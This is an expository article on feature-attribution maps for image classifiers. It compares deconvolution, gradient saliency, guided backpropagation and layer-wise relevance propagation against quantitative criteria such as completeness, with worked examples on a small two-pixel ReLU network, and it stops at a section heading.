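# Quantitative criteria linking attribution maps to the output of neural networks

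## Attribution maps and the criterion that was found missing

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image for its role in one output of a neural network. Researchers usually draw it as a colour overlay, so it is also called a heatmap. People use these maps, for example, to check whether a classifier that labels a photograph "boat" relies on the hull or the water behind it, or to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. The scores are only as informative as their mathematical relation to the network's output. For deconvolution, one of the earliest methods for deep networks, nobody had stated such a relation, and critics objected to this from 2015 on.

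### From pixels to a class score

Most of this work began with convolutional networks for image classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a typical one on 1.3 million labelled photographs. It repeats a few simple operations to turn a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into one number for each of 1,000 classes.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The first layer of this network has 96 of them, each 7 by 7 pixels. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, has large values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z,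 0). A unit is off when its ReLU returns zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (3 by 3 here), which leaves a coarser grid for the next layer. In the last few layers, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer, plus a constant called the bias.

The final sums are the class scores, or logits. The softmax then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Attribution methods usually explain the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason when describing a related technique that generates images to maximise a score. They noted that the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. With two classes at scores 2 and 0, the first has probability 0.88. If the second score drops to −2, that probability rises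 to 0.98, though the evidence for the first class hasn't changed. The survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also defines the function to be explained as the logit, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as a function with values between 0 and 1. The logit for an image x, written f(x), is the number that a map has to account for.

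The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input value. Each is the rate at which f changes when that value alone changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single pass from the output back to the pixels. For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every image. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. Simonyan and colleagues based their saliency maps on this first-order Taylor expansion, scoring each pixel by the size of the derivative there.

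*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one number per input feature. This definition is so loose that an array of random numbers qualifies as an attribution map, as does the output of an edge detector, which ignores the model. A map must therefore meet some further condition to explain f(x).

### The criticism of deconvolution

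Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution to show which pattern in an image excites a particular feature inside the network. They set every other activation in that feature's layer to zero and sent the remaining one backward through the layers to the pixels. Other researchers, including critics, applied the same procedure to the class score.

In their review of earlier work in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) objected that deconvolution has no theoretical criterion to "directly connect the predicted output to the produced pattern" in quantifiable terms. They also objected that the method uses information from the particular image only in its backward pass through max-pooling layers. The article appeared online in August 2016 and in print in November 2017, but the first objection had appeared in the same words in the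 preprint (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015).

Samek and colleagues give two reasons why they think the link is missing. In the backward pass, deconvolution discards negative signals, which could represent evidence against the class. It also does not normalise the signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can determine most of the map. They therefore conclude that no analytic expression relates the scores to the network's output, f(x).

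This criticism is partly unfair, because Zeiler and Fergus never offered their pictures as a breakdown of a class score. But they did write that the reconstructed structures are weighted by their contribution to the feature's activation, which is a quantitative claim, and they gave no equation for it. Deconvolution's similarity to the gradient, which has a precise meaning, is a better defence but not a sufficient one. Simonyan and colleagues showed in 2013 that the two methods follow the same steps except at the ReLU, but changing the rule at every ReLU is enough to make the result something other than the derivative of f. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes the output of both deconvolution and guided backpropagation, a variant it introduced, as an "imputed version" of the gradient.

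The critics also had a stake in the matter, as all five had co-written a paper introducing a competing method. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) based that method on conservation, the requirement that the pixel scores add up to f(x). This is the kind of link they regretted not finding in deconvolution. However, producing the missing equation would easily answer their criticism, so its validity depends on whether that can be done, regardless of who made it.

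They objected to saliency maps for a different reason. They granted that an explicit formula ties these maps to the output, but they wanted to know what in the image is already evidence for a car, whereas a derivative indicates what change would make the image more or less like a car. In one of their examples, a picture of a scooter, the gradient is large on the empty street because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, even though the street itself is poor evidence for a scooter.

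### What goes wrong without a link

If a pixel has a score of 0.3 and the scores add up to an output of 12, the pixel accounts for one fortieth of that output. If the score is a derivative, f rises by about 0.3 per unit of brightness, for small changes. Scores in a deconvolution map have neither interpretation. Multiplying the whole map by ten doesn't change how it looks or how it ranks the pixels, and makes it no more or less correct. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the requirement that scores sum to a change in output "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". This matters most where someone uses the output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, where a customer might reasonably ask how much of the premium comes from each entry in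 the file.

Scores without a unit also can't be compared between images. Suppose an engineer wants to know how heavily a classifier relies on backgrounds, and averages the background scores over a thousand photographs. If one map's values are ten times larger than the rest for reasons unrelated to the classifier, that map will dominate the average. Samek and colleagues raise this problem for both deconvolution and saliency maps. Their criticism seems too harsh for saliency maps, because derivatives of the same output with respect to the same brightness scale have a common unit. One can compare them as sensitivities, but not add them up as shares of the output.

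The most worrying failure is a map that looks right but carries no information about the network's decision. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave VGG-16, a standard image classifier, a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the top class and for other classes picked at random. The saliency maps were noisy but changed greatly with the class. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produced clean, recognisable pictures that stayed almost the same for every class. Nie and colleagues argue that both methods in effect recover part of the input image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, strikingly resembles that of several attribution methods. Viewers tend to approve of a map that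 shows the cat's outline, even though that outline is already present in the photograph.

If maps had to sum to the class score, a class with a score of 12 and another with a score of 3 could not have identical maps. The maps could still be proportional, though, and would then look identical on screen, because software commonly rescales maps before drawing them. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled theirs to run from −1 to 1, and noted that the sum property usually can't be seen in a picture. Linking maps to the output therefore protects people who work with the numbers much more than people who only look at the pictures.

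### Three things a criterion can be

"Criterion" covers at least three kinds of statement, which need not be distinguished for a linear model because the weight wᵢ supplies all three. It is the rate of change of the output with respect to pixel i. Multiplied by the pixel's difference from a reference value, it gives the pixel's share of the total change in output, and the shares sum to that total. Multiplied by any other change in the pixel, it predicts the effect of that change exactly. In a network with ReLUs, a single number per pixel generally can't do all three.

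**A local rate of change.** Here the score hᵢ is the partial derivative, and the guarantee is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + h₁δ₁ + … + hₙδₙ,

with an error that shrinks faster than the change δ itself. Nothing follows for large changes. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the trouble with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the only input gets no credit, although it alone took the output from 0 to 1. This is why *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) separates local attribution, which describes infinitesimal changes, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. (The baseline, x′, is a reference input that stands for absent information, such as a black image.)

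One criterion requires the scores to sum to the output, Σhᵢ = f(x), or to the difference from a baseline, Σhᵢ = f(x) − f(x′). The second form is known as completeness, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), the benefit is that each score becomes a portion of the change in the function's value, with none of the change left unaccounted for. But the criterion is a single equation, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores. A map that puts all of f(x) on the top-left pixel and zero everywhere else satisfies Σhᵢ = f(x). Methods that rely on this criterion therefore need further rules to divide the total among the pixels, and most of the differences between them are in those rules.

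**A prediction of what the output does when pixels change.** One version asks that for every set S of pixels, replacing the pixels in S by their baseline values lowers the output by the sum of their scores:

f(x) − f(x with S replaced) = Σ hᵢ over the pixels i in S.

When S is the whole image, this criterion is the same as completeness. The top-left-pixel map meets it in that case but fails for nearly all other sets. If a network's pixels interact, no map can in general meet the criterion for every set at once, and in practice researchers settle for a small average error over a chosen family of changes. The meaning of the scores also varies by method. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that some methods give the change in the function value directly, while a gradient must first be multiplied by the input.

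Samek and colleagues say that the gradient has an explicit relation to the output, so they count a local rate of change as a link. They found none of the three kinds of link in deconvolution.

### Criteria and tests

A criterion is a statement about a method, proved under stated assumptions for every input. Sarpong and Commey describe the claim that a method satisfies completeness as a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a data set. A test is an experiment on a particular network and particular images, and another network may give a different result.

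Zeiler and Fergus tested deconvolution from the start by sliding a grey square across an image and recording how strongly a feature responded. The response fell sharply when the square covered the region that deconvolution had highlighted, and they took this as validation of their pictures. The test is evidence that the pictures point to the right place on the examples shown, but it doesn't give the brightness of any pixel a meaning. Deconvolution also clearly beat a random ordering of regions in Samek and colleagues' own experiment. A method can thus do reasonably well in a test without satisfying any criterion. Conversely, the top-left-pixel map meets the accounting identity but would do badly in almost any experiment.

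Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could separate a bad map from a flawed model or from the side effects of altering the data. When an altered image gets a lower score, the map may have been right about the altered pixels, or the network may never have seen such an image in training. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace the difficulty to the lack of ground truth, since nobody knows what the correct map for a deep network looks like. Proofs avoid that problem but leave open whether the proved property is the one a user needs.

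### A two-pixel network

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the differences between methods concrete. It has two inputs, to be thought of as two pixels, one hidden layer of three ReLU units, and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(2x₂ − x₁).

The image to explain is x = (3, 1).

| Hidden unit | Value before the ReLU | Value after the ReLU | Output weight | Term in f |
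|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The output is f(3, 1) = 5 − 1 + 0 = 4. The unit ReLU(x₂) counts against the class, so a method that discards negative signals will treat it differently from one that keeps them. The unit ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) has the largest output weight but is off. With x₂ held at 1, it switches on when x₁ drops below 2, so small changes around (3, 1) leave it at zero, but larger ones may turn it on. There are no bias terms, so the black image (0, 0) has output 0. With black as the baseline x′, a map that must sum to f(x) and one that must sum to f(x) − f(x′) therefore both have to sum to 4.

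## What deconvolution, saliency maps and guided backpropagation compute

Deconvolution, saliency maps and guided backpropagation each send a signal from the chosen output back to the pixels and differ only in how they handle it at each ReLU.

### The backward rules

A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Going backward, all three methods multiply the signal by the transpose of that matrix, so a connection with weight 0.5 passes half of the signal from its upper end to its lower end. For a convolution, as Zeiler and Fergus explain, this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the signal. This step doesn't use the biases or depend on the image. Zeiler and Fergus intended it to undo the filtering, but the transpose of a matrix is not generally its inverse, so the step doesn't generally recover the layer's input.

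Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood but not its position, so deconvolution needs the positions recorded in the forward pass, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches. It sends the backward signal to the recorded position and zero to the rest of the neighbourhood. The gradient does the same, because a small change in one of the smaller values has no effect on the maximum.

At the ReLU, let z be the value that entered the unit in the forward pass, and R the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass. Each method either passes R on unchanged or replaces it with zero:

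- The gradient passes R if z > 0.
- Deconvolution passes R if R > 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes R only if z > 0 and R > 0.

The gradient's rule follows from calculus. A unit that is off stays off under a small change to its input, so it passes none of that change on to the output. Zeiler and Fergus chose their rule because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, and they wanted the reconstructed maps to be non-negative too. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two conditions in *Striving for Simplicity*. They wanted to block negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation under study.

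On the two-pixel network at (3, 1), with a starting signal of 1 at the output, the three rules give:

| Hidden unit | z | R | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Resulting map (x₁, x₂)** | | | (2, −2) | (0, 3) | (2, −1) |

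The last row is the sum of each unit's signal multiplied by its input weights. For deconvolution that is 1 × (2, −1) + 2 × (−1, 2) = (0, 3). The third unit is off for this image and contributes nothing to the output of 4, yet it adds 4 to the score for x₂, while the first unit subtracts 1.

### What the scores predict

If x₁ rises from 3 to 4, the output rises from 4 to 6. The gradient predicts this rise exactly, since its score for x₁ is 2. The deconvolution map is (0, 3) before and after, so x₁ has a score of 0 although it alone caused the change. The map's score for x₂ also has the wrong sign. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.2 lowers the output from 4 to 3.6, while a score of 3, read as a rate of change, would mean a rise of 0.6. The gradient again predicts the change exactly, and guided backpropagation predicts half of it.

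The gradient succeeds because it gives the first-order Taylor expansion, which is exact in this network as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. The same holds in a deep network, but the region of inputs where no unit switches may be tiny. Simonyan and colleagues took a large derivative to mean that a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot, and expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used their maps to seed a segmentation algorithm and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, a contest to draw boxes around objects. They got 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%, though they had trained only on class labels. Large derivatives therefore tend to fall on or near the object.

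The derivatives are still not shares of the output, since they sum to 0 and the output is 4. Computing shares also requires the pixel values, for instance by multiplying each derivative by its pixel. Simonyan and colleagues also took absolute values, and in colour images the largest over the three channels, so their saliency map for (3, 1) is (2, 2). Losing the signs is harmless for finding an object, but the map no longer shows that increasing x₁ raises the score and increasing x₂ lowers it.

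Two changes to the small network support both reasons that Samek and colleagues gave for the missing link in deconvolution, the dropped negative signals and the lack of normalisation. Changing the output weight of ReLU(x₂) from −1 to −5 lowers the output at (3, 1) from 4 to 0 and makes the gradient (2, −6), but the deconvolution map stays at (0, 3) because deconvolution drops the negative signal. Restoring that weight and raising the output weight of the third unit from 2 to 20 leaves the output and gradient at their original values, since the unit is off, but changes the deconvolution map to (−18, 39). The same output can therefore come with very different maps. Different outputs and gradients can also share a map, so no formula can recover f(x) or its rate of change from the map alone. The guided backpropagation map is (2, −1) throughout, so it correctly stays the same after the second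 change but fails to reflect the first.

Zeiler and Fergus actually start from the activation, not from 1, which multiplies the whole map by the output and gives (0, 12). This doesn't help much, because the scores now sum to three times the output, and the factor of three comes from this network's weights.

### Image-specificity, continuity and sign

Samek and colleagues compared saliency maps and deconvolution with their own favoured method, layer-wise relevance propagation, on six properties, including the relation to the output. According to them, layer-wise relevance propagation has all six. The scooter example and the problem of adding up scores across images come from the same comparison. Of the remaining properties, dependence on the image counts most against deconvolution.

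In a network without pooling, deconvolution uses nothing from the forward pass except the size of the starting signal. The two-pixel network has no pooling, so its deconvolution pattern is (0, 3) for every image, including the black one. Samek and colleagues saw the same thing in a handwritten-digit network without pooling. When they rotated the digit slightly, the heatmap didn't rotate with it.

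Springenberg and colleagues had encountered this problem earlier, because their best networks had no pooling layers. Deconvolution without switches gave sensible pictures of what the lowest layers had learned, but no recognisable structure for higher ones. They explained that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it. They then added max-pooling to the trained network to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because this pooling had been added only after training, they also tested a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

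The gradient does poorly on continuity because a small change in the image can switch a unit on and make the gradient jump. With x₂ held at 1, the gradient is (2, −2) at x₁ = 2.1 and (0, 2) at x₁ = 1.9, although the output only moves from 2.2 to 2.0. Samek and colleagues credit deconvolution with avoiding such jumps, but the credit seems undeserved. Without pooling, the deconvolution pattern can't jump because it doesn't depend on the image at all, and with pooling it jumps whenever the maximum moves to another position.

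They also fault both methods for not separating evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, likewise argues that deconvolution and guided backpropagation cannot identify negative influence on the output. This claim needs a small correction, because the guided map above does give x₂ a negative score, since no ReLU follows the last filtering step. But the −1 comes from the first hidden unit, which supports the class. The map omits the contribution of ReLU(x₂), the unit that counts against the class. A negative score in such a map therefore reflects real negative influence, but not all of it.

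### Why random networks return the picture

The small network doesn't explain why deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce such recognisable pictures. Nie and colleagues found an explanation by studying networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that a map could reveal. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores:

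fₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ is the i-th filter, and Vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to class k. All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Each method then forms its map by placing a weighted sum of filters at each patch and adding the results over all patches. The gradient weights a filter by V, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation weight it by ReLU(V). The gradient and guided backpropagation include only the filters that respond to the patch, those with wᵢ · yⱼ > 0, while deconvolution includes all filters.

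Theorem 1 concerns guided backpropagation. The weights ReLU(V) are never negative, so filters can't cancel through their weights. The included filters all point to the patch's side of the space, and in every other direction they average out when there are many of them. Their mean is (c/√(2π)) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, a scaled copy of the patch. The overlapping copies add up to the image:

guided backpropagation map ≈ x, for every class k.

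The formula doesn't depend on the class because ReLU(V) has the same average for all classes. Nie and colleagues thank a reader for finding an error in the proof, but the mean given here is correct, and the theorem depends on it. The theorem also requires the patches to have roughly equal norms. In a real photograph they don't, and because the formula divides each patch by its norm, the result is closer to the image with its local brightness evened out.

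Recovering the image requires both selecting filters by patch and weighting them positively. The gradient selects filters by patch but weights them by V, which is negative as often as positive, so the copies of the image cancel. Deconvolution uses positive weights but includes every filter regardless of the patch, and the filters average to zero. By Theorem 2, both maps are approximately Gaussian noise. This is the right result for the gradient, because the network's weights are themselves noise.

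The number of filters needed grows with filter size, so convolution helps by keeping filters small. For 3 by 3 filters on three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network would need far more units, because each one takes the whole image as its patch. The experiments support this analysis. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation returned a recognisable cat, while the other two methods returned noise. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters, even on a smaller image.

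Max-pooling makes deconvolution fail in the same way as guided backpropagation. The position that wins a pooling neighbourhood almost always has a positive response, so the switches select filters that respond to the patch, which deconvolution alone does not do. Nie and colleagues argue that a unit probably wins its neighbourhood if and only if its response is positive. A positive response can't be sufficient in general, since several units in a neighbourhood may be positive and only one can win. But the argument hardly depends on this, because if the winning filters correlate positively with their patches, their average does too. Adding a pooling layer to the random network turned the deconvolution map from noise into a cat, with some odd texture that they attribute to the imperfect match between winning and having a positive response.

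### From random weights to trained ones

The theorems cover a shallow random network of a kind not used in practice. Nie and colleagues extend them to deeper random networks by showing that the signal arriving at the first layer is still approximately Gaussian with mean zero, provided the layers are wide enough that some dependence between weights can be ignored. They also give an argument for trained networks, but do not prove a theorem.

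Trained filters don't point in all directions. In the first layer most of them detect edges, so patches without edges get no response and vanish from the map. The method therefore recovers only part of the image, and maps from a trained network look like outlines with the background removed. The class still doesn't matter. In VGG-16 the convolutional layers feed into fully connected ones, and Nie and colleagues suggest that the backward signal from any unit in the first fully connected layer produces nearly the same pattern, F(x). A class map is a weighted sum over those units with non-negative weights. If each unit contributes the same F(x), the sum is F(x) times a number, which rescaling the map removes.

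There is little support for this second part. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random and showed that the histograms of their incoming weights look alike. But two units can have identical histograms and still attach their large weights to different features. The claim that all these units give the same pattern is better treated as a hypothesis to be judged by the maps themselves.

There is fairly good evidence that maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation depend little on the class being explained. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it a busby (a fur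 hat). The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two barely changed. Maps from guided backpropagation also stayed nearly the same when they gave the fully connected layers random weights, an early form of the randomisation tests that later authors built on.

So their conclusion that the two methods are "unrelated to the decision-making" of the network is too strong. The trained convolutional filters determine which patches survive, and those filters also contribute to the decision. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that in VGG-16 the pattern hardly depends on which class score one chooses. Tests on a trained ResNet-50, a network whose signals can skip layers, gave broadly similar pictures with an extra grid-like texture, for which they had only a conjecture. Eight years later, Sarpong and Commey still report the insensitivity of guided backpropagation to the weights as an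 empirical finding rather than a theorem, which is consistent with what has been proved.

### Switches, masks and the choice of neuron

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) had already examined how much a map depends on the neuron being visualised. They separated the starting signal of the backward pass, which selects a neuron, from the information recorded during the forward pass. That information consists of the pooling switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, the ReLU masks that show which units were on. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, kept the switches and masks fixed, and changed only the starting signal. They tried the most active neuron, another neuron at random, and a random positive mixture of all neurons. The maps barely differed, especially when they started from deep layers.

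This undermines the original use of deconvolution more than the lack of an equation does. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the images that most excite a feature, then applied deconvolution to them. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such images are already representative of the feature. If the backward pass mostly redraws the image, the result will look specific to the feature whichever neuron the signal started from. Zeiler and Fergus report an apparent counterexample, in which the images that most excite a feature seem to have little in common, but deconvolution shows grass in the background of each. Part of this focus on the grass may come from the neuron's receptive field, the region of the image connected to it, because a network with random weights showed a similar concentration. Nobody has shown whether the receptive field accounts for the grass.

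More surprisingly, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient, too, highlights whatever foreground object the network detected in their pictures, regardless of the class neuron selected. Nie and colleagues cite them in support of the opposite view, that saliency maps are very sensitive to the class. Both observations could be true, because a noisy map can change at nearly every pixel, which produces a large distance between the maps for two classes, while the bright region stays over the same object. The individual derivatives would then differ between classes, as they must if the scores respond differently to the pixels, but a viewer would learn little about the class from the bright region.

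A segmentation experiment by Mahendran and Vedaldi supports the same conclusion. They used maps from AlexNet to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs. About half of the object categories were not among the network's training classes. They scored the outlines by intersection over union, the area shared with the true outline divided by the area covered by either. The gradient scored 57.1%, their version of guided backpropagation 55.6% and deconvolution 48.3%. A blob that was the same for every photograph scored 46.3%. Deconvolution was thus barely better than this baseline, which ignores the image, and it labelled fewer pixels correctly (75.9% against 79.0%).

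Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much of the image the switches and masks retain, by training a second network to reconstruct it from them. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches cut it by another 15%. Deconvolution therefore has access to most of the retained information, even though it doesn't use the masks. But switches and masks record only where units responded and which ones were on, not how strongly they responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to the phase of a Fourier transform, which preserves the edges of an image even when all the amplitudes are scrambled. This would explain why a map can reproduce outlines faithfully even though its values mean little.

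The sharpness comes from the ReLU in the backward pass, the same rule that breaks the link to the output. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight combinations of backward rules on one photograph, and edges appeared only in those that included this ReLU. Replacing the switches with a fixed position at the centre of each neighbourhood made the pictures only slightly less clear, as long as the masks remained.

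*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a more general reason why the map barely depends on the chosen neuron. A backward pass multiplies the starting signal by one matrix per layer. If the matrices have no negative entries, their product approaches rank 1 as layers accumulate, so every starting signal produces nearly the same pattern, up to a factor. The filters in deconvolution and guided backpropagation have negative entries, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 showed the same convergence for both methods.

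## Layer-wise relevance propagation: maps that sum to the output

Unlike deconvolution, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from an equation that relates its scores to the network's output. Bach and colleagues require the scores in every layer to sum to the output, f(x), and then look for rules for passing scores backward that meet this requirement.

### Conservation, one neuron at a time

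Each neuron receives a relevance, which is its share of the output. The output neuron starts with all of it, so its relevance is f(x). In the backward pass, every neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed into it. Bach and colleagues call each part a message and write Rᵢ←ₖ for the message from neuron k to its input i. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives:

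Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ.

It must also pass on exactly what it has:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ.

These two equations are enough to prove conservation. Summing Rₖ over a whole layer gives the sum of all messages that leave it. Summing Rᵢ over the layer below gives the sum of all messages that arrive, and these are the same messages. The two layers therefore have the same total. Repeating the argument from the output down to the pixels gives

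f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = sum of the pixel scores.

The proof does not use the activation function, so it also covers networks without derivatives. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) states the condition in matrix form. Each neuron has a column that lists the fraction of its relevance that goes to each input, and the method conserves relevance if every column sums to 1.

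*Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017), by Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, credits Landecker and colleagues with an earlier method for hierarchical networks, contribution propagation, whose rule at each unit also conserves the total. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of conservation constraints rather than an algorithm, so any division of relevance that satisfies the two equations qualifies.

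### Rules for dividing relevance

Neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i and bⱼ is the bias. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

In the two-pixel network at (3, 1), the three hidden units contribute 5, −1 and 0 to the output of 4, and these contributions are their relevances. ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) receives 6 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and passes those amounts back. ReLU(x₂) passes its −1 to x₂. The resulting map is (6, −2), which sums to 4. The third unit is off and gets nothing, unlike in deconvolution.

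Biases break the exact sum. The inputs of neuron j contribute only zⱼ − bⱼ, so together they receive Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias 1, the bias absorbs a quarter of the relevance. If the inputs contribute 5 and the bias −1, the inputs receive five quarters of the relevance, the extra quarter in effect coming from the bias. Bach and colleagues allow the missing part to go back to the inputs, for example in equal shares. This restores the total but attributes to the pixels a constant that doesn't depend on them.

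The basic rule also fails when zⱼ is zero, and Bach and colleagues worried that messages could become arbitrarily large when zⱼ is small. Their epsilon rule therefore uses a positive constant ε and replaces the denominator zⱼ with zⱼ + ε if zⱼ is positive and with zⱼ − ε if it is negative. This stabiliser absorbs relevance too. Without a bias, a neuron with positive zⱼ loses the fraction ε/(zⱼ + ε) of its relevance, so a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

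The alpha-beta rule avoids small denominators differently, by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions, each including the bias if it has that sign. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions carry relevance. A later variant, the gamma rule, multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ and then applies the basic rule. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

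| Rule | Map at (3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (6, −2) | 4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (4.85, −0.85) | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 (positive-only) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (16, −16) | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (4, −1.07) | 2.93 |

An ε of 1 is far larger than anyone would use on a network this small, but it makes the lost relevance visible. The fourth row does not conserve relevance even though it satisfies α − β = 1, the condition that *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) and other papers give for conservation. This happens because ReLU(x₂) has one positive contribution and no negative ones, so its β fraction is 0/0. Common implementations add a small ε to each denominator, which makes the fraction zero, and the unit passes on −8 although it received only −4. So when β is not zero, conservation also requires every neuron with nonzero relevance to have contributions of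 both signs.

### One total, many maps

The basic rule gives x₂ a score of −2, which counts against the class, and the positive-only rule gives it 0. Both maps sum to 4, as does the map for every value of γ in between, so conservation doesn't determine a unique map.

Bach and colleagues acknowledge that summing to the output does not guarantee a meaningful map, and they give a counterexample. For a linear classifier whose output f(x) is a bias plus one term per input, they divide f(x) among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. Near (3, 1) the two-pixel network is the linear function 2x₁ − 2x₂, with terms 6 and −2, so the scores are 4 × 6/8 = 3 and 4 × 2/8 = 1. These sum to 4, but every pixel's score has the same sign as the output. Bach and colleagues reject such a map because real images usually contain evidence both for and against the classifier's decision. They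 prefer to give each input its own term plus an equal share of the bias, which here gives (6, −2).

Their objection applies equally to one of their own rules, the one with α = 1 and β = 0. All its fractions are non-negative, so no pixel can get a score of the opposite sign to the output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) made this a requirement in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, the preprint of the 2017 article, where they call a map consistent if it conserves the output and has no negative scores. They acknowledge that this assumes the model has found no contradictory evidence. That assumption is false for the two-pixel network, where ReLU(x₂) counts against the class.

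Consistency doesn't determine a unique map either. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading f(x) evenly over all the pixels is consistent, and so is assigning all of it to the top-left pixel. In the two-pixel network, the top-left-pixel map is (4, 0), which is also what the positive-only rule produces. Bach and colleagues suggest a further constraint. When a neuron has positive relevance and positive total input, an input with a larger positive contribution should never receive a smaller message. This rules out assigning everything to an arbitrary input but still permits equal shares.

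### The basic rule is gradient times input

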